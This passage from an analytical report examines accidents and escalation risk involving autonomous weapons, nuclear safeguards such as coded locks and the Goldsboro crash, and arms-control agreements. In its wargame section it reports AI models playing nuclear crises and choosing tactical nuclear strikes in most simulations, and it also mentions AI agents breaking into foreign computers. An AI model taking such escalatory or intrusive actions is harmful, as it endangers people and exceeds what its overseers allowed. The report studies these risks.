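Michael Horowitz worries about a slower effect, on nuclear planning. In *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, he says conventional military autonomy is potentially a "large risk" in crises, because a country that fights at machine speed can also lose more quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he writes that leaders who fear such a defeat might plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning alone, or give officers advance permission to use them. An accident would then be more dangerous even if no AI controlled a nuclear weapon. Horowitz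 also gives the counterargument that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeats that leave them little time.

### India's missile in Pakistan

On March 9, 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres from the border. The missile was unarmed. It destroyed a wall and hurt nobody, according to The Wire.

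In a statement on March 11, India's Defence Ministry said that "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused the launch, which it called "deeply regrettable" (DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022)). By August, India was instead blaming three officers, who a court of inquiry found had departed from standard procedures (Kadidal, 2022).

The air force explained how the launch happened in a court filing that became public in 2024. According to *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan?* (Negi, 2024), the missile's combat connectors had stayed plugged into a junction box. A road convoy was about to move the missiles as part of an inspection, and its commander had not made sure that every missile's connectors were unplugged first.

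Plugged-in connectors make a launch possible, but somebody or something still has to start it. Kazmi, a critic of India writing for a Pakistani institute, quotes a finding that the combat crew knew about the connectors and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching". If the quotation is accurate, somebody took steps to launch while a live missile was connected, much as the Taiwanese petty officer did in 2016, and "technical malfunction" was a misleading description. The Quint asks whether a malfunction and the breach of procedure both played a part.

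The inquiry heard 16 witnesses and held three members of the combat team responsible, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. The air force dismissed all three. One, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court, saying the air force had blamed him unfairly. The air force was judging its own people, so the division of blame is less certain than the fact that the missile was connected.

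Pakistan made the flight public on March 10, a day before India admitted it. Pakistan's military said its air force had detected a fast object over India, seen it turn towards Pakistan and followed it until it crashed about seven minutes after detection. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, although the two armies have a hotline.

Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation but did not retaliate. Bloomberg reported at the time, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong with the Indian launch. Neither government has confirmed this.

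Several things probably kept the accident from escalating. Seven minutes was hardly enough for Pakistan's leaders to decide on a response, and once the missile had landed, they could see that it had done little damage and that no others were following. The two countries were not in a military crisis, and a country starting a war would be unlikely to fire a single unarmed missile. India's admission may have helped, but it came two days later, so it can't explain why Pakistan held back on the first night.

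Most of this was luck. The missile could have been armed and hit a crowded building, or the accident could have happened during fighting. In May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days, and Pakistani officers would have had little reason then to think that one more BrahMos was an accident.

India's government told the High Court in 2023 that the misfire of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The government was defending its dismissal of officers over the misfire, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The accident shows that two nuclear powers can avoid war after such an event, but one case is very little evidence of how often they would.

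### What wargames can add

Because real cases are rare, researchers also use wargames, in which people play the leaders of countries in an invented crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one set in a future East Asia where all sides had many autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who helped design it, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to escalation at the same speed.

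The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, describes the moves in the game. After early manoeuvres by both sides, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with people aboard.

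Wong says these first human deaths made it "a different game". China fired missiles at the Japanese and American ships, causing casualties. The ships withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had gone on.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves, as the foundation describes them, better support a different explanation. China may have seen its attacks on uncrewed targets as low-risk because they killed nobody, and so misjudged how Japan and the United States would react. People, not machines, decided to sink the submarine. The players also used the autonomy settings on their weapons to signal resolve. This is worrying because a setting chosen to impress a rival may not be the safest one.

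RAND's analysis suggests that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because losing a machine gives a country less reason to retaliate. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The finding is plausible but based on a single war game, and other players might have behaved differently.

A larger study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), examined a malfunction in a game where 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats near Taiwan face an American carrier group that has a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied what they told teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Each team recommended rules for using the weapon, but the president used it regardless of their advice, and it misfired and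 killed Chinese militia members. The teams then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

China's posture affected what the human teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. An accident may therefore matter less than how the other side behaves after it. However, with only 48 teams, the study could easily have missed small effects. A more basic limit is that every team played the country whose weapon had misfired, so the game couldn't show how Chinese leaders would interpret the deaths.

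The latest war games often have AI models as players. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), advanced models made the decisions in simulated nuclear crises and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players avoided war in the first two versions, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons in the third version, in which League and Dawson gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

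They ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves, whereas Payne had his players choose from a list. So they can't tell whether the goal, the format or the models themselves cause escalation. Repeating a game thousands of times would not remove a bias that the model has every time. In their games about the Napoleonic wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before, which suggests that the model was sometimes reproducing history. These studies are about AI that makes or advises on decisions, not about how leaders respond to a malfunction.

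### The Cuban missile crisis and the sceptics

Horowitz examines the greater speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over them, according to GovAI's talk summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. He has also reconsidered the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, imagining autonomous ships in place of crewed ones.

During the American blockade of Cuba, President Kennedy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* pass on October 25 to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time. Autonomous ships ordered to stop every Soviet vessel would have stopped it unless somebody had changed their orders first. But they would have had no frightened crews, and the loss of one would have killed no sailors. Imagining the crisis with such ships can help identify dangers, but nobody can rerun it to measure them.

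A leader who wants a threat to be believed might also be tempted to give up control on purpose, including the ability to make an exception like Kennedy's. Payne cites 2025 experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control.

Sceptics can point to an incident on October 27, during the same crisis, when a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. In this report's terms that was an unauthorised use rather than an accident, but Washington still had to work out what it meant, as it would after an accident. Khrushchev was furious with the officer, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate. According to History News Network, a writer named Voorhees argues that these reactions confirm how determined both leaders were to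 avoid nuclear war.

The wider record also supports the sceptics. Iran did not go to war with the United States after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, nor did China after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade, although both governments doubted that the attack was a mistake. Leaders usually have good reasons to avoid a war they didn't plan, and those reasons still apply after an accident.

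One exception came in August 1964, when American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a second North Vietnamese attack that almost certainly never happened. The United States bombed North Vietnam in response, and within days Congress gave President Johnson broad authority to use force. American leaders were already considering a wider war, and the false report gave them a reason to act. Accidents are least likely to escalate when neither side wants to fight, so cases from calm years are poor evidence of what would happen in a crisis when one side does.

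The record is also short. Even if ten serious accidents between rivals had all passed without war, the chance of war per accident could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, by the method testers use for weapons. The true chance is probably far lower, but even a low one matters if accidents become more common. If 1 in 100 accidents leads to war, the chance of at least one war is about 10% over ten accidents and about 63% over a hundred.

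## Safeguards against accidental use

Engineers can build safeguards into a weapon, commanders can make them part of a crew's routine, and rival governments can agree to warn each other when an accident happens. The United States had tried all three with nuclear weapons by the early 1970s, so these weapons provide the longest record of the benefits and drawbacks of safeguards.

### Locks and arming devices

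Crews kept the plutonium or uranium of early American bombs apart from the high explosives until they needed the weapon. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material built in. This kept them ready at any moment but made safety depend mostly on switches and circuits. Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American bombs, concluded in 1959 that the need for readiness ruled out absolute safety. Nuclear safety was a matter of "playing percentages", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

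A coded lock, or permissive action link, keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code, which stops a thief or a disobedient crew. According to the National Security Archive, Sandia recommended such locks in October 1961, when allied troops were about to train with American weapons based in their countries. Some later locks used six-digit codes and shut down after a few wrong entries. A thief with ten guesses at a million possible codes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the right one. The lock protects much less against a crash or a fire, which can damage circuits without anyone entering a code.

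Locks that require a code make nuclear weapons less ready for use, because the code might never arrive. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command disliked this risk so much that it set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied it. Nobody is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without permission, but this is weak evidence that the locks work, because hardly anyone is known to have tried.

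The US Navy long used a simpler barrier on its ships, a removable part that the local commander kept until he decided to fire. William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, wrote that this arrangement was "intolerable" for submarine-launched missiles because it made them less ready.

Another kind of device finishes arming a weapon only after the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of real use. In a ballistic missile, it closes the last circuits during the launch, so a technician can't arm the warhead by dropping it or connecting the wrong wire. The device reduces readiness only slightly, because a missile fired on purpose goes through a launch anyway, but a faulty sensor would make the weapon a dud. Some of the resistance to these devices came from pride. When Sandia's engineers called them "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

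### The Goldsboro crash

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. The crew had left both bombs on "safe", but the breakup pulled out safety pins meant to stay in unless the crew attacked, and both bombs began to arm.

| Barrier | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pins | Pulled out | Pulled out |
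| Parachute, which a normal drop requires | Opened | Stayed closed |
| High-voltage battery | Started | Never started |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed on "safe" | Impact turned its indicator to "armed" but broke its contacts |

Parker Jones, a Sandia safety official, reviewed the accident in 1969. He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. By his count, three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) notes that Jones's review corrected several errors in a popular account of the crash, including an exaggerated yield, so he was unlikely to be overstating the danger.

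Maggelet (2013), who runs a blog on nuclear accidents, calls the story "unfounded hysteria". He points out that two crew members had to send the bomb electrical power at a specific voltage and for a specific time before the switch could turn to "arm".

Maggelet is right about how a crew armed the bomb, but hitting the ground turned the second bomb's switch at least partly without any of those steps. The same type of switch had also failed in other incidents, according to the National Security Archive. The first bomb can fairly be described as one switch away from exploding, but this doesn't mean that the switch was likely to fail.

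The crash also shows that counting barriers can mislead, just as counting reviewers can. If four barriers fail independently, each in 1 crash in 100, all four will fail in 1 crash in 100 million. If three of them always fail together, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000.

A device that senses real flight might not have helped, because the first bomb fell from a bomber under an open parachute. Only the switch depended on whether anyone had meant to drop it. Sandia's later designs therefore combine "strong links" and "weak links". A strong link closes only when it receives a particular pattern of signals, which a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part that the bomb needs in order to explode and that fails early in a fire, so the bomb becomes a dud before the heat can make the strong link fail.

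These improvements came slowly. The Air Force kept flying bombers with nuclear weapons aboard until 1968, and stopped after two more crashes, in Spain and Greenland. Officials then set a new standard, which the National Security Archive summarises as at most a one-in-a-million risk of accidental detonation per year for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. By the 3/*n* rule that testers use, confirming that figure from experience would take three million years without an accident.

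Engineers have to rely on analysis to judge a weapon's safety, and a review in the mid-1970s found that for some crash conditions they couldn't calculate how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials decided that further studies and gradual improvements were enough, because no weapon had yet detonated by accident. In 1974 Sandia had warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed repair or retirement. Its staff showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to make the point, and some of the officials were furious. One weapon whose safety was disputed, a short-range missile carried by bombers, stayed on alert aircraft until 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned loading it in peacetime.

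### Limits on area, time and target

Autonomous weapons need a different kind of barrier, because they are designed to attack without a person's approval. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and International Committee of the Red Cross President Mirjana Spoljaric called for limits on where, when and for how long such weapons operate, and for a way to switch them off in time, the Russian news agency TASS reported.

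The idea that weapons should disable themselves is older than computers. A 1907 convention required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. A 1996 protocol requires that no more than 1 in 1,000 anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery still work after 120 days.

An invented example shows how much such limits can reduce the risk. Suppose a drone with one warhead searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, and a new civilian vehicle appears in each square kilometre every two hours. The drone will come across about 100 vehicles. If it mistakes 1% of them for targets and finds no real target first, it has a 63% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. If its operators limit it to 10 square kilometres and half an hour, it will come across two or three vehicles, and the chance falls to about 2.5%.

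Limiting the types of target a weapon may attack reduces its error rate. Civilians rarely drive anything that looks like a tank or emits signals like an air-defence radar, so a weapon restricted to tanks and air-defence radars is less likely to attack civilians by mistake than one that attacks trucks.

These limits also let real targets escape. A tank that drives out of the approved area is safe from the drone, and an enemy can exploit the limits or use jamming to cause errors in the drone's estimate of its position. The case for these limits rests mostly on reasoning like the example above, since no military seems to have published accident rates with and without them.

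### What crews and commanders can do

| Procedure | Failure it stops | Cost in readiness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | One person's mistake or misconduct | More staff, and no launch if one is missing | One person's error was enough on the Chin Chiang in 2016 and in Hawaii in 2018 |
| Separate live and practice equipment | A drill that fires a real weapon or raises a real alarm | Extra equipment, or a weapon out of service | Mixing the two led to the NORAD alarm of 1979 |
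| Independent confirmation of alarms | A false alarm from one faulty source | Minutes of delay | Sensor data exposed the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 |
| Incident reporting | The same fault in another unit | Staff time, and a risk of leaks | Israeli data revealed the Patriot's clock fault in 1991 |
| Training with machine failures | Trust in a wrong display | Less time for other drills | Mostly studies of crews that lacked it |

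Much of this evidence comes from accidents where the safeguard was missing. Comparisons of similar units with and without the safeguard would be stronger evidence, but militaries have rarely published them.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or use it alone. Designers can build the rule into the equipment. Strategic Air Command's bombers got a second arming switch, mounted away from the first, so that another crew member had to confirm the intention to release a bomb. But a second person helps only if they check. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, after several people who should have noticed the warheads did not check properly.

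Armies can separate practice from live firing without making practice much less realistic. In the 1980s, crews of the Army's Pershing II nuclear missile practised on computers that ran the countdown to one second before takeoff. Stevens feared that this could allow an unauthorised launch. Army captain John Wagner solved the problem with a device in the missile's first stage that had to receive a coded signal before the missile could fly. A crew could then rehearse almost every step of a launch without being able to complete it. A similar device might have prevented the accidents on the Saratoga and the Chin Chiang.

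An air-defence crew often can't wait for an independent source to confirm a track, but its commander could decide in advance which kinds of track need confirmation and which are too urgent to delay for it.

Incident reporting has proved hard to establish. Carl Carlson, the physicist who apparently wrote Sandia's 1959 study, had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services. He asked the Pentagon to pass information on every accident to the agency that designed the weapons. Civil aviation offers a better model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and regulators generally don't punish honest errors that are reported promptly. A military version would have to keep some reports secret, but air-defence crews could at least learn about each other's near misses.

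Simulator training can show operators failures they would rarely see on duty. If a system misidentifies 1 aircraft in 10,000 and an operator watches 50 a day, he will see one such mistake every 200 days on average. An instructor with a simulator can show him five in an afternoon. Without simulators, it would be hard for Patriot crews to follow Hawley's advice to learn where their system fails.

### Agreements between rivals

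When a weapon does go off by accident, the other side needs to find out quickly what happened. Several agreements try to ensure this.

| Agreement | Who is bound | What it requires | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | United States and Soviet Union, now Russia | Maintain safeguards; report at once any accident or unexplained warning signal that could lead to nuclear war; announce missile launches towards the other country | Consultation only |
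| Incidents at sea agreement, 1972 | The same | Keep ships and aircraft at a safe distance; don't simulate attacks on the other side's ships; announce dangerous exercises | Regular meetings of naval officers |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | India and Pakistan | Report at once any nuclear weapons accident that could spread fallout across the border or lead to nuclear war | Consultation only |
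| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Nobody legally; China and the United States made it | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Nobody checks |

None of these measures reduces readiness much, since they involve sharing information and behaving considerately and don't take weapons out of service. Their weakness is that each government decides when the duty to report applies. In November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter expressing concern about NORAD's false alarm, which newspapers had already reported. The 1971 agreement covered false alarms only if they could lead to nuclear war, and American officials insisted that this one could not.

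The incidents at sea agreement has the best record. American and Soviet naval officers credited it with reducing dangerous encounters, and they kept meeting when relations were bad in the early 1980s. But relations had also improved around the time it was signed, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction it caused. The agreement also did not stop deliberate acts, such as in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

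The India–Pakistan agreement was of little use in the BrahMos accident of 2022 because the missile was not a nuclear weapon. A separate 2005 agreement requires the two countries to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but it does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. Rivals could close such gaps by agreeing to report any weapon that crosses the border, whatever it carries.

Governments can send these reports by hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty in June 1967, in what Israel called a mistake, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship and not to join the war. But the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister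 declined a call from his American counterpart.

The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not rule out AI in the warning systems that inform that decision. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed more broadly that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Without a text, it is unclear whether a commander who approves 1,000 targets at once is involved enough to meet the requirement.

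### Directive 3000.09 and the political declaration

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that American officials said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

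More concretely, the directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that its operators intended, or else stop or request new instructions. It also bars a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator from selecting new targets.

The directive binds only the American military. The department's own officials review compliance, so outsiders have to trust them. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a yearly review. The deadline passed in early September, and officials were still working on the revision later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report. No new version appears to be public.

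Other American guidance could affect how strictly officials apply the directive. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them, NDTV reports.

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 sets a 10-day target for legal reviews of weapons and bars a military service from repeating a safety review unless a change creates new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a special task force, according to ExecutiveGov. Cutting duplicate reviews makes sense, but if rejecting a request takes more paperwork than approving it, some doubtful weapons will probably be approved.

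Other countries have made similar promises. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and by late 2024 more than 50 countries had endorsed it, though not Russia or China. Endorsers agree to test systems throughout their lives, train users to understand the technology's limits, and build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. These are sensible measures against the kinds of accident that have happened, but the declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections.

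### The Geneva text

On September 5, 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines, agreed on a non-binding text about lethal autonomous weapons (Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text describes what such weapons are, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply.

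After Russia and the United States pressed for changes, the passages most relevant to accidents were removed from the text in the last hours of talks. The final version doesn't mention predictability, reliability, or the design and development of weapons. An earlier draft had also required a person to verify any target identified by AI before an attack, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*.

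Requiring a person to verify targets would not have prevented every accident, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. The loss of "reliability" is harder to justify, because the same convention's 1996 protocol already sets a numerical standard for mines, so its members know how to write one. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would be harder to check, because a software update can change how a weapon behaves without changing anything an inspector can see.

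The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. At a conference that ended on November 21, members gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

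Those states could write a treaty without the opponents, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they would presumably stay out of this treaty too. It might still put pressure on them and would bind the smaller countries that buy such weapons.

### The US–China incident channel

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost the same, though the White House wrote "SI incidents" where the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents".

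Neither announcement defined an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* argues that the 1963 hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but that AI incidents have no shared definition. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He added that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 supports his point, because a government relying on OpenAI for information would have learned of it late.

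The channel was apparently still unfinished in November. Bessent said then that the two countries were setting it up so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). For now it commits the two governments to very little, and there is no public arrangement for checking whether they use it. It is also unclear whether the channel would cover an autonomous weapon. The navies and air forces of both countries would be wise to settle that before one of their drones hits a ship by mistake.

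### Can safeguards make things worse?

Nuclear accidents give some support to Perrow's objection that safety devices add complexity. At Goldsboro, cords attached to the safety pins helped to pull the pins out when the aircraft broke up. A programme to remove the cords was already under way. In December 1964, technicians doing a security check on a Minuteman missile's electronics in South Dakota repeatedly removed and replaced a fuse. This fired a small rocket on the missile, and the warhead fell about 75 feet to the silo floor without exploding.

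Safeguards that remove a hazard, such as unloading a launcher before a drill, avoid this problem. An explosive that is hard to set off also needs no extra circuit to prevent accidental detonation. Where designers have to add a part, they can design the weapon so that it won't work if the part breaks, as with a weak link. This makes the weapon somewhat less reliable, but a dud is usually better than an accidental explosion.

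Another objection to safeguards is that people take more risks when they feel protected. In 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk that sealed-pit weapons would detonate accidentally a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". This confidence presumably made it easier to approve flights with the new bombs.

If a safeguard cuts the chance of an accident on each mission by a fraction *f*, commanders can fly 1/(1 − *f*) times as many missions before the expected number of accidents returns to its old level. Missions would have to increase a hundredfold to cancel out a safeguard that prevents 99% of accidents, but only double to cancel out one that prevents half, and a doubling is easy to imagine with cheap drones. An approval for an autonomous weapon could therefore cap the number of missions as well as the area and time of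 each.
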